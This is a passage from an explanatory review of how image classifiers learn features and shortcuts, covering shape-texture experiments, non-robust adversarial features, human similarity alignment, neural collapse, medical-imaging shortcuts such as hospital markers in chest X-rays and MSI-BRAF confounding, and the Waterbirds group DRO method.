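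| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 depended most on local shape. The newer training recipe used the same architecture but a longer schedule and more varied alterations of the training pictures, which removed much of this dependence. CLIP, which learned from photographs paired with captions, came closest to people. Some newer models did not improve, such as EfficientNet, which kept only 24% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted.

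These results rule out the strongest version of the texture hypothesis. Shuffling would hardly affect a network that only counted textures, since each square keeps its texture. But comparing 80% with 28% isn't quite fair, because the two manipulations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues' measurements show that the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures is safer. With texture reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20%, so the network still seems to rely on texture more than people do.

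The shuffle also creates artificial edges, which may themselves confuse a network. Some newer training recipes blank out squares of the picture, so part of the rise from 28% to 62% could come from training on damaged pictures. The researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and these may not be typical.

The two experiments can give different results without either being wrong, because a conflict test measures which cue has more weight, while a removal test measures whether the network can still classify images without a cue. Suppose a network adds 3 to its cat score for fur and 1 for a cat's outline, and subtracts the same amounts for an elephant's skin and an elephant's outline. For a cat with elephant skin, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, and the network gives "elephant" a probability of 88%. If we remove the texture from an ordinary cat photograph,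 the outline still contributes 1, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 73%. Texture decides every conflict in this network, but removing it does not lower the network's accuracy.

Both experiments suggest that a standard ResNet-50 depends on small-scale detail more than people do, but that this isn't a fixed property of convolutional networks. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on satellite and aerial photographs, where classes such as fields and residential areas consist largely of repeated patterns, it relied much more on texture.

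### Features people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks use patterns people don't notice, as well as cues people can name, such as shape, texture and colour. An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. An altered photograph of a dog still looks like the same dog to people, but the network may classify it as a cat with high confidence. The paper proposes that the alteration adds real evidence for "cat" that people can't see. Many researchers had previously treated such errors as malfunctions caused by the peculiarities of high-dimensional inputs or by chance patterns in the training set.

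Their definitions make this precise. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst permitted small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a feature has an average agreement of 0.5 with the label, but an invisible change to the pixels can lower that agreement by 0.8. The feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but under attack its average agreement falls to −0.3 and it points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call this a non-robust feature. The ordinary training loss does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

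To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify normal photographs, they built a training set in which almost no other features were of any use:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph, say of a dog, they picked a target class, say "cat".
3. They adjusted the pixels, within a small limit, until the network classified the photograph as a cat.
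4. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although people still see a dog.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these altered photographs with their new labels.
6. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. In one version, the researchers picked the target classes at random, so visible features carried almost no information about the labels. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat. Visible features then predict the training labels, but a network that relied on them would call normal dogs cats on the test. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which merges part of ImageNet into a few broad classes.

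| Training set | Accuracy on normal photographs, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on normal photographs, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gave a lower but more striking result. The network reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%, even though every visible feature indicated a wrong answer. It must have learned something from the invisible alterations that also occurs in normal photographs of cats.

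In the reverse experiment, the researchers took a network trained to resist adversarial examples and built pictures that reproduced its last-layer activations, which removed most features that this network didn't use. An ordinary network trained on these pictures was accurate on normal photographs and also fairly resistant to attack. When they built the pictures from an ordinary network instead, the newly trained network was again accurate but had almost no resistance. The vulnerability therefore comes at least partly from the data.

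These features are hard to classify as either core or shortcut features. Unlike grass behind a cow, they may keep predicting the label wherever photographs look normal. But people who label a picture "cat" don't mean a pattern of pixels they can't see. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

Several replies have narrowed the claim. Gabriel Goh estimated how much the new network could have learned from slight traces of the target class in the visible features, and found that this leakage could account for some of the accuracy in the random version. Ilyas and colleagues describe the amount as small. Leakage can't explain the fixed-rule result as easily, because the visible features there would lead the network to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns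 nothing useful about normal photographs. So some adversarial examples are closer to malfunctions, and the theory explains only part of why adversarial examples exist.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, since the networks used to extract them had learned from labels. If the features helped only other networks trained with labels, we would learn more from them about supervised training than about cats. The relabelling experiment can't rule out this possibility, because both of its networks learned from labels.

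### Which picture is the odd one out?

Researchers can also compare a network's representation with human concepts by testing whether the network and people treat the same things as similar. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used 1.46 million human choices. For each choice, a person saw pictures of three different objects and picked the one least like the other two, such as the candelabra when shown with a cat and a dog. People often disagree when the answer is less obvious, as with a knife, a table and a candelabra, so even a perfect model could match only about 67% of the choices. Guessing would match a third.

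A network's choice comes from its activations. For the activation vectors x_i and x_j of two pictures, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

S_ij = (x_i · x_j) / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖)

The two pictures with the highest similarity form a pair, and the third is the odd one out.

Across the networks in the study, accuracy on ImageNet had almost no relation to agreement with people (a correlation of 0.099). Agreement depended mainly on the training data and the loss function. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones, and architecture made little difference. ImageNet accuracy did correlate closely with accuracy on a similar test whose right answers came from a data set's own broad categories. Better classifiers were therefore better at grouping pictures into those categories, but their similarity judgments were no closer to people's.

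The activations already contained much of the missing structure but gave it the wrong weight. Muttenthaler and colleagues used some of the human choices to learn a linear transformation, which stretches some directions in the activation space and shrinks others. The transformation improved agreement with people on new pictures and on two other data sets in which people had arranged pictures by similarity. With it, the models trained on captions or on a very large labelled collection reached 60% to 61.5% agreement. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover, but those related to sport or royalty were harder, especially from networks trained on ImageNet alone. A tennis ball and a racket are related because people use them together, which a label for each object doesn't convey.

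A later study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), shows more exactly where the labels help. The researchers collected odd-one-out choices that tested the boundary of a class, compared things within one category, or compared things from broadly different categories. They tested vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and learn how each patch relates to the others.

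At class boundaries, people agreed with each other 89% of the time. The supervised classifiers came close to this, and the largest exceeded it at 94%. Within categories, people agreed 66% of the time, but ViT-B, a mid-sized classifier, matched only 46% of their choices. Across broad categories, people agreed 62% of the time and ViT-B matched 36%, hardly better than guessing. ViT-B represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

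This is roughly what one would expect from labels that name 1,000 classes but leave out how they are related. The loss rewards a network for separating lizards from lettuce, but not for placing lizards nearer to dogs than to lettuce. Labels can't be the only cause. DINOv2, a vision model trained without class labels, did better across broad categories, at 57%, but also fell short of people.

To supply the missing relations, the researchers then adjusted a large "teacher" model to fit human similarity choices, used it to generate many more such choices for ImageNet pictures, and fine-tuned other networks on them. The fine-tuned networks each matched 66% to 69% of the human choices across broad categories. They could exceed the agreement among people because the test compared them with the majority's answer. Their representations of lizards moved closer to those of other animals. Fine-tuning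 also raised the correlation between the models' uncertainty and the time people took to make these choices from nearly zero to about 0.5.

The new structure also helped the networks learn new classes from a single labelled example each, raising accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. Some of these gains may come from the teacher model's other knowledge and not from the human choices. Still, a representation closer to human concepts did better under several kinds of distribution shift, which suggests that meeting the third test of success can help a model meet the second.

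Training on much more data, including text, doesn't seem enough to close the gap. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that handles both images and language. It roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models, but did clearly worse than the fine-tuned ones.

### What the labels add

To find out what labels contribute, we can compare networks trained with and without them. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) compared DINOv2, which was trained without labels, with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. They tested whether any single activation could separate a broad category, such as birds or vehicles, from everything else. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that the activation ranks a random member of the category above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

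In the final layer, the supervised network passed a threshold of 0.70 for 11 of 12 categories, and DINOv2 passed it for 9. When the researchers combined 50 activations to separate animals from everything else, the supervised network scored 0.977 and DINOv2 scored 0.831. They conclude that labels sharpen a structure that is present without them.

Their comparison can't establish this because the training data differ too. The supervised network was trained on ImageNet and DINOv2 on a separate collection of 142 million pictures, although the paper says the two models differ only in their training objective. The test pictures also came from ImageNet, which favours the supervised network. Its advantage isn't uniform, since DINOv2 had the better single activation for primates, furniture and food, and both networks passed the threshold for all 12 categories one layer before the last. The comparison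 does show that a network can form many of these categories without any labels.

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, made a cleaner comparison by training on the same pictures with and without labels. Contrastive learning makes two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping it in different ways, and trains the network to give them similar representations while pushing the representations of different pictures apart. Without labels, the training pushes a picture of a dog away from every other picture, including pictures of other dogs. The version with labels differs only in that it doesn't push pictures of the same class apart.

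To test the results, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each network's activations, with 100 labelled examples per class.

| Data set | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 72.9% | 81.3% |

Training with labels raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, but training without them still gave most of the accuracy. Part of the advantage is unsurprising, because the network trained with labels had already used the labels of all its training pictures, which came from the same classes as the test.

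Luthra and colleagues also prove that the two losses are close when there are many classes. With C equally large classes, they differ by at most

log(1 + e² / (C − 1))

This is about 0.60 for 10 classes and 0.07 for 100. With 100 classes, only about 1% of the other pictures belong to the same class as any given picture, so leaving them out changes little. But the bound holds for every way of dividing the pictures into classes of that size, including a random one, so it can't explain why the unlabelled network's clusters match "dog" and "cat". That match must come from the pictures themselves, the alterations that the training treats as unimportant, and the network's inductive bias.

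### What the labels remove

Class labels also make a network discard information. Late in the training of a large classifier, when it already fits nearly all of its labels, researchers observe a pattern called neural collapse. The representations of all training pictures in a class move towards a single point, so the differences within the class shrink. The central points of the classes spread out until they are all equally far apart. If we measure from the average of these points, the cosine of the angle between any two of them is

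−1 / (C − 1)

In a fully collapsed network with three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. With 1,000 classes it is about −0.001, so each class is almost at right angles to every other. A tabby is then exactly as far from a Siamese cat as from a teapot, as it is in the codes for the labels.

Luthra and colleagues prove that their contrastive loss with labels reaches its minimum in a collapsed state, and they cite similar results for cross-entropy. These proofs assume that each picture's representation can be chosen freely. In a real network, similar pictures tend to produce similar activations, so collapse is usually incomplete.

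Their experiments measured how far the collapse went. For classes i and j, they divided the variance within class i by the squared distance between the two class centres:

V = σ_i² / ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²

Training with labels reduced this ratio substantially, while training without labels reduced it only modestly. But both kinds of training greatly reduced the variance along the line connecting the two centres, which is the variance that causes errors. Suppose pictures of dogs vary equally in 100 directions, with a variance of 0.01 in each, and their centre is at distance 1 from the centre for cats. The total variance is 1, so the ratio V is 1 and the dogs look widely scattered. Along the line to the cats, however, the variance is only 0.01, so a linear classifier can easily separate the two. The other 99 directions can hold information about breed, pose or setting without affecting this separation.

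Training should therefore remove more of this information when the labels are coarser. If every dog is labeled "dog", complete collapse removes the differences between breeds. If the labels name the breeds, the network has to keep those differences but can lose the differences between two beagles. A network trained on broad classes because its first application needed nothing finer may be a poor starting point for a finer task later.

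Fine labels can still produce broader concepts. ImageNet's labels name breeds and never just "dog", yet in Nalagatla and colleagues' comparison, the supervised network had a single activation that separated dogs from everything else with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.666 for DINOv2. If the network had fully collapsed, nothing would have placed the breeds near one another. The probes that Reizinger and colleagues trained on ImageNet networks also suggest incomplete collapse, because they could detect properties that no label named, such as texture. ImageNet networks therefore seem to fall between full collapse and the full recovery of hidden factors that their theorem describes.

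## Do medical image classifiers learn the disease they are labelled for?

Doctors can usually test for the condition a medical label names without using the image, for example with a laboratory test for an infection or sequencing for a mutation. Researchers can therefore compare a classifier's answers with the disease itself, not only with what people see in the image. Hospitals also differ in their machines, patients and habits, so each new hospital brings a distribution shift.

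In this field, an internal test uses new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and an external test uses patients from elsewhere. Most studies report the AUC, which here measures how well the classifier ranks patients with the disease above those without it.

### Recognizing the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The X-rays labelled with pneumonia made up 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

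A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on test X-rays from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The combined AUC is higher than either because it also includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. If a patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and a patient without it comes from the NIH, a network can rank the two correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

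Networks can easily recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. One network trained to do this was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each hospital. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the image to mark left and right, but it could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided the X-rays into 49 regions, almost three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty.

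To test whether this affects diagnosis, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Internal AUC | External AUC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
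| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on internal tests, and the gap between its internal and external results was larger. Someone comparing only the internal results would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana. The external results are imprecise because the Indiana data contained only 39 X-rays labelled with pneumonia. The gap between internal and external results was statistically significant for all four uneven sets, but the differences among the external results may be partly due to chance.

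The labels also differed between hospitals. A text-reading program labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays from radiologists' reports, and it counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Some of the drop between hospitals may therefore come from differences in what counted as pneumonia. Such differences explain the pattern in the table less easily, since all five sets used the same labelling rules.

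Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. The researchers only noticed this when they looked through the images by hand.

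Some shortcuts would even pass an external test. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A network that detects tubes could do well at every hospital that treats the condition this way, but still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.

### Marks outside the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive X-rays, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did very well on test X-rays from the same sources but lost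 half their performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, where both classes came from the same region, also did poorly on the original combined dataset.

The researchers tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in what the label meant probably did not cause it.

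The researchers then looked for the features the networks used. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the answer, highlighted the lungs in some X-rays, but also the left-right markers, the image edges and the patient's shoulders. Because such maps can mislead, the researchers also altered the images. Swapping the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of another negative X-ray multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. These single examples show that the networks relied on such features, but not how often the features determined the answer.

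The networks may have used real signs of the disease. When the researchers trained a separate pair of networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones, this pair made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does, and also changed the markers and borders. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from the disease. This is an indirect estimate based on the half of the performance that disappeared in the external test and on shortcuts that may have survived it, such as the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, which networks could recognize in both collections.

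*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* reports a more extreme example, in which the healthy X-rays came from one collection in training and a different one in the test. One network still found 96% of the COVID-19 cases, but it correctly identified almost none of the healthy patients. It had most likely learned what the first collection of healthy X-rays looked like and classified everything else as COVID-19.

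### When the shortcut is another disease process

A metal token has nothing to do with pneumonia, so it's clearly a shortcut. Shortcuts are harder to recognize when networks predict cancer biomarkers, because they can be real properties of the tumour. A biomarker is a measurable property that helps doctors choose a treatment, such as a gene mutation. Finding one normally requires a laboratory test, but hospitals already have stained slides of most tumours. Researchers therefore label digitized slides with the laboratory results and train networks to predict the biomarker from the tissue. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* reviewed 110 such studies, published up to March 2026.

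One prediction target is mutation of the gene BRAF, which occurs in 10% to 15% of colorectal cancers that are not inherited. These mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), in which the tumour can't repair certain copying errors in its DNA. Tumours with MSI often look distinctive, with many immune cells, pools of mucus, or solid sheets of cells in place of glands (Popa, Șiancu and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*). If most slides labelled "BRAF mutated" look like this, training strengthens the connection from these features to the BRAF label, as it did for grass and cows.

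Suppose a network has learned nothing about BRAF and answers "mutated" whenever a tumour looks like MSI. Suppose also that it recognizes MSI perfectly. This is how it would do on 1,000 invented patients:

| Patients | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated | Correct answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 120 | 880 | 91% | 0.84 |
| 150 with MSI | 90 | 60 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 850 without MSI | 30 | 820 | 96% | 0.50 |

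Over all the patients, the network looks like a good BRAF test. Among those with MSI, it predicts "mutated" every time, and its accuracy falls to 60%. Among the others, it never predicts "mutated", so it misses all 30 mutations, but its accuracy rises to 96% because mutations are rare in that group. The AUC shows the failure in both groups. This is stratified evaluation, in which researchers divide the test patients by a suspected shortcut and measure performance within each group, where the shortcut can't help because it doesn't vary.

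Real networks do somewhat better than this one. In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict many alterations at once and tested it on 645 patients from other cohorts. It had an AUC of 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. Among patients without MSI, AUCs for the gene mutations were mostly between 0.60 and 0.70, so the network had learned some weak signs of the mutations besides MSI. The BRAF result in this group is based on only 39 mutated tumours.

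The researchers also trained the network without the MSI label, and its AUC for BRAF hardly changed (0.82 instead of 0.83 in one cohort). The labels for the mutations that accompany MSI were apparently enough for the network to learn what MSI looks like.

### Four cancers

In the largest study of this problem, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues examined 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They first looked for biomarkers that occur together, or exclude each other, more often than chance would predict. They then tested networks trained to predict one biomarker within groups of patients defined by another biomarker, by the number of mutations in the tumour, or by the tumour's grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks). They used permutation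 tests, which shuffle the data many times, to estimate how large a difference to expect from chance alone.

Performance often fell substantially within these groups. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the networks scored just over 80% on certain tasks, while predictions from grade alone scored about 75%. Pathologists already record the grade, so they could get most of this performance without the networks.

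The researchers' replies to reviewers, printed in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, give more detailed figures. TP53 is a gene that is often mutated in cancer, and the oestrogen receptor is a protein that doctors test for to help choose breast cancer treatment.

| Biomarker and patients | AUC, all grades | AUC, within a grade |
|---|---|---|
| TP53, breast cancer | 0.84 | about 0.73 |
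| Oestrogen receptor, breast cancer, White patients only | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
| TP53, endometrial cancer, internal test | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53, endometrial cancer, external test | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |

For the breast cancer rows, the researchers trained a separate model for each grade. Those models had fewer patients to learn from, which may explain part of the drop. The endometrial rows don't have this problem.

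Another model did worse than chance on the external high-grade endometrial cancers, with an AUC of 0.36, down from 0.70 on high-grade cases in the original collection. The researchers attribute this to TP53 mutations being more common in high-grade tumours in the original collection and less common in the external one. But every tumour in this comparison was high-grade, so differences in grade can't explain why the model ranked them in the wrong order. Subtler differences in appearance among high-grade tumours might explain it, or the result might partly reflect a small sample.

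After a reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the models in the study, Dawood and colleagues added TITAN, a large model pretrained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports, and also trained networks to predict all the biomarkers together. Performance still dropped within the groups. The cause therefore probably lies in the data, in which the biomarkers rarely vary independently, rather than in the networks' design.

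But a drop within a group doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut. If a mutation makes a tumour grow more abnormally, a high grade is partly an effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the real evidence. Gustav and colleagues similarly regard the appearance of MSI as part of a shared pattern, not as a confounder. Their team and Dawood's largely agree on what the networks detect, but disagree on whether it should count as a feature of the BRAF mutation.

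Distinguishing the two matters in practice because their treatments differ. Doctors treat many tumours with MSI using drugs that help the immune system attack the cancer, whereas a BRAF mutation calls for drugs that block the mutated protein's signals. A network that confuses them could lead to the wrong treatment for patients who have one but not the other. The same confusion does less harm if the network only chooses which patients to send for a laboratory test, a use Dawood and colleagues consider acceptable with caution.

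SciTechDaily reported on a 2025 study in which Lin, Tsai and colleagues compared four pathology models across patients of different race, gender and age. They found performance gaps between groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, including some where the groups had similar numbers of training samples. One explanation they propose is that the models use mutations that are more common in some populations as a sign of the cancer.

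### Where labels have worked

MSI itself is one of the more successful labels. A meta-analysis of 30 studies found a pooled sensitivity of 0.90 (the share of MSI tumours the networks detected) and a pooled specificity of 0.86 (the share of other tumours they cleared). If 150 of 1,000 patients have MSI, a network with these figures flags 135 of them, along with 119 patients who don't have it. About half of the flagged patients have MSI, and 98% of the cleared patients don't. A hospital could therefore send only the 254 flagged patients for laboratory testing, if it accepts missing one MSI case in ten.

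Pathologists knew how MSI tumours tend to look long before anyone trained a network on them, so the label corresponds to something visible on the slide. The network that reached an AUC of 0.93 for MSI reached only 0.65 for the gene KRAS, although the training slides were the same and the labels came from the same sequencing. Even from the MSI label, networks learn the concept imperfectly. Gustav and colleagues found that their network gave low scores to MSI tumours without the typical appearance. Dawood and colleagues found that predictions of MSI also got worse when they divided the patients by BRAF status, so the confusion between MSI and BRAF occurs in both directions.

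The evidence of benefit is stronger in breast screening, where researchers have tested AI in a randomised trial. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with an AI system. The system marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Screening had missed these cancers, or they had grown quickly afterwards. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening, which was what it was designed to test. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard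 screening. The rate of false alarms was the same, and the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

A trial like this measures whether patients benefit, which accuracy on stored images can't establish. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* (Loukopoulou, Koliarakis and Tsiaoussis, 2026) found that the methods with the most impressive accuracy were often the least rigorously tested. But the mammography trial doesn't show which features the network used. It tested the network together with radiologists, who could overrule it, using one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country.

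The successes and failures differ in three main ways, although with so few cases this is an interpretation and not a tested result.

The successful labels correspond to a visible sign. Tumours and calcium deposits show up on many mammograms, and microsatellite instability (MSI) changes the tissue, while many mutations leave only faint traces. But a visible sign doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the disease. COVID-19 can cloud the lungs, and the networks still relied on markers that were easier to use.

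Training on images from several hospitals also helps, but only if the disease isn't concentrated in some of them. Zech and colleagues' network trained on two hospitals did better in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on one (0.725 and 0.756), although the small number of cases makes this uncertain. But mixing hospitals also let the network use the shortcut that inflated its internal result.

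Finally, the labels need to come from a sound reference test. A biopsy can confirm that a suspicious area on a mammogram is cancer, while labels made by searching reports for mentions of pneumonia partly reflect how cautiously the radiologists write. Popa and colleagues point out that even MSI has two reference tests. One detects missing repair proteins and the other detects the resulting changes in the DNA, and in rare tumours they disagree. Networks trained on different tests therefore learn slightly different concepts. A good reference test doesn't prevent shortcuts either, since the BRAF network used them even though its labels came from sequencing.

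### Auditing the data before training

Stratified and external tests find a shortcut only after someone has trained a model. G-AUDIT, a method by Drenkow and colleagues (2026), checks the data for likely shortcuts before training. For each attribute recorded with the examples, such as the patient's age, the hospital or the type of scanner, it measures utility, which is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability, which is how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. These correspond closely to predictivity and availability, and an attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

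Zech and colleagues' X-rays show how detectability and utility work together. Networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, so its detectability was high in all five training sets, but its utility varied. One measure of utility is the share of uncertainty about the label that the attribute removes. When the pneumonia rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, knowing the hospital removed about 17% of the uncertainty about who had pneumonia. With rates of 9% and 1%, it removed about 10%, and with equal rates it removed none. The gap between internal and external performance followed the same order and nearly vanished in the balanced set, a pattern that an audit could have predicted without training a pneumonia classifier.

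A high score is only a warning, because a network may not use an attribute that it could use, and the audit can't show whether using it would be wrong. For example, age is easy to estimate from many medical images and also predicts many diseases, often for good biological reasons. Someone who knows the disease has to decide whether age belongs to the intended concept, as with tumour grade and BRAF.

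The method can also miss shortcuts, because it can only examine recorded attributes. Nobody had recorded colour inversion in the Mount Sinai X-rays or shoulder height in the COVID-19 collections. If a dataset records the hospital, that may serve as a proxy for some of these differences, but not for those between images from the same hospital.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* deals with part of this gap by testing properties of the image itself. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to one possible shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can tell the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the data contain that shortcut. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A detective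 for sharpness wouldn't find a metal token or a chest tube, though, so a collection can pass these tests and still contain a shortcut that nobody tested for. Removing a known shortcut, or training a network not to use it, requires other methods.

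## Can data and training methods tie a label to the intended feature?

Researchers test most methods for preventing shortcut learning on data in which they planted the shortcut themselves. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the most common example, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

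| Group | Training pictures | Accuracy of the rule "water means waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |

A rule that ignores the bird and uses only the background is right for 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures, or 95%. If acc_g is the accuracy in group g, and n_g of the n training pictures belong to that group, then

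average accuracy = Σ_g (n_g / n) · acc_g

worst-group accuracy = min over g of acc_g

The background rule has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. It averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test pictures, but only 60.0% in the worst group. Yet it classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorized many of the exceptions from details that don't help with new pictures.

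### Changing how much each group counts

The simplest remedy is to draw training examples equally often from all four groups. Half of the birds on water are then waterbirds and half are landbirds, so the background no longer predicts the label. Each image of a waterbird on land appears about 62 times as often during training as each image of a landbird on land.

Equal sampling gives every group the same influence, although some groups may be harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss:

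min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here θ is the network's weights, ℓ is the loss on picture x with label y, and E_g is the average over group g. In plain training, waterbirds on land have only 1.2% of the weight in the average loss, so a network can do badly on them while its average loss stays low. In group DRO, the objective depends only on them while they are the group with the highest average loss.

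The program gives each of the four groups a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. After computing the loss on an example from group g, it multiplies q_g by e^(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights so that they still add up to 1. It then multiplies the training step for that example by q_g. Suppose all four weights start at 0.25 and the losses are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.2 for waterbirds on water, 1 for landbirds on water and 2 for waterbirds on land. With η = 0.5, one update per group raises the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.42 and lowers that of landbirds on land to 0.16.

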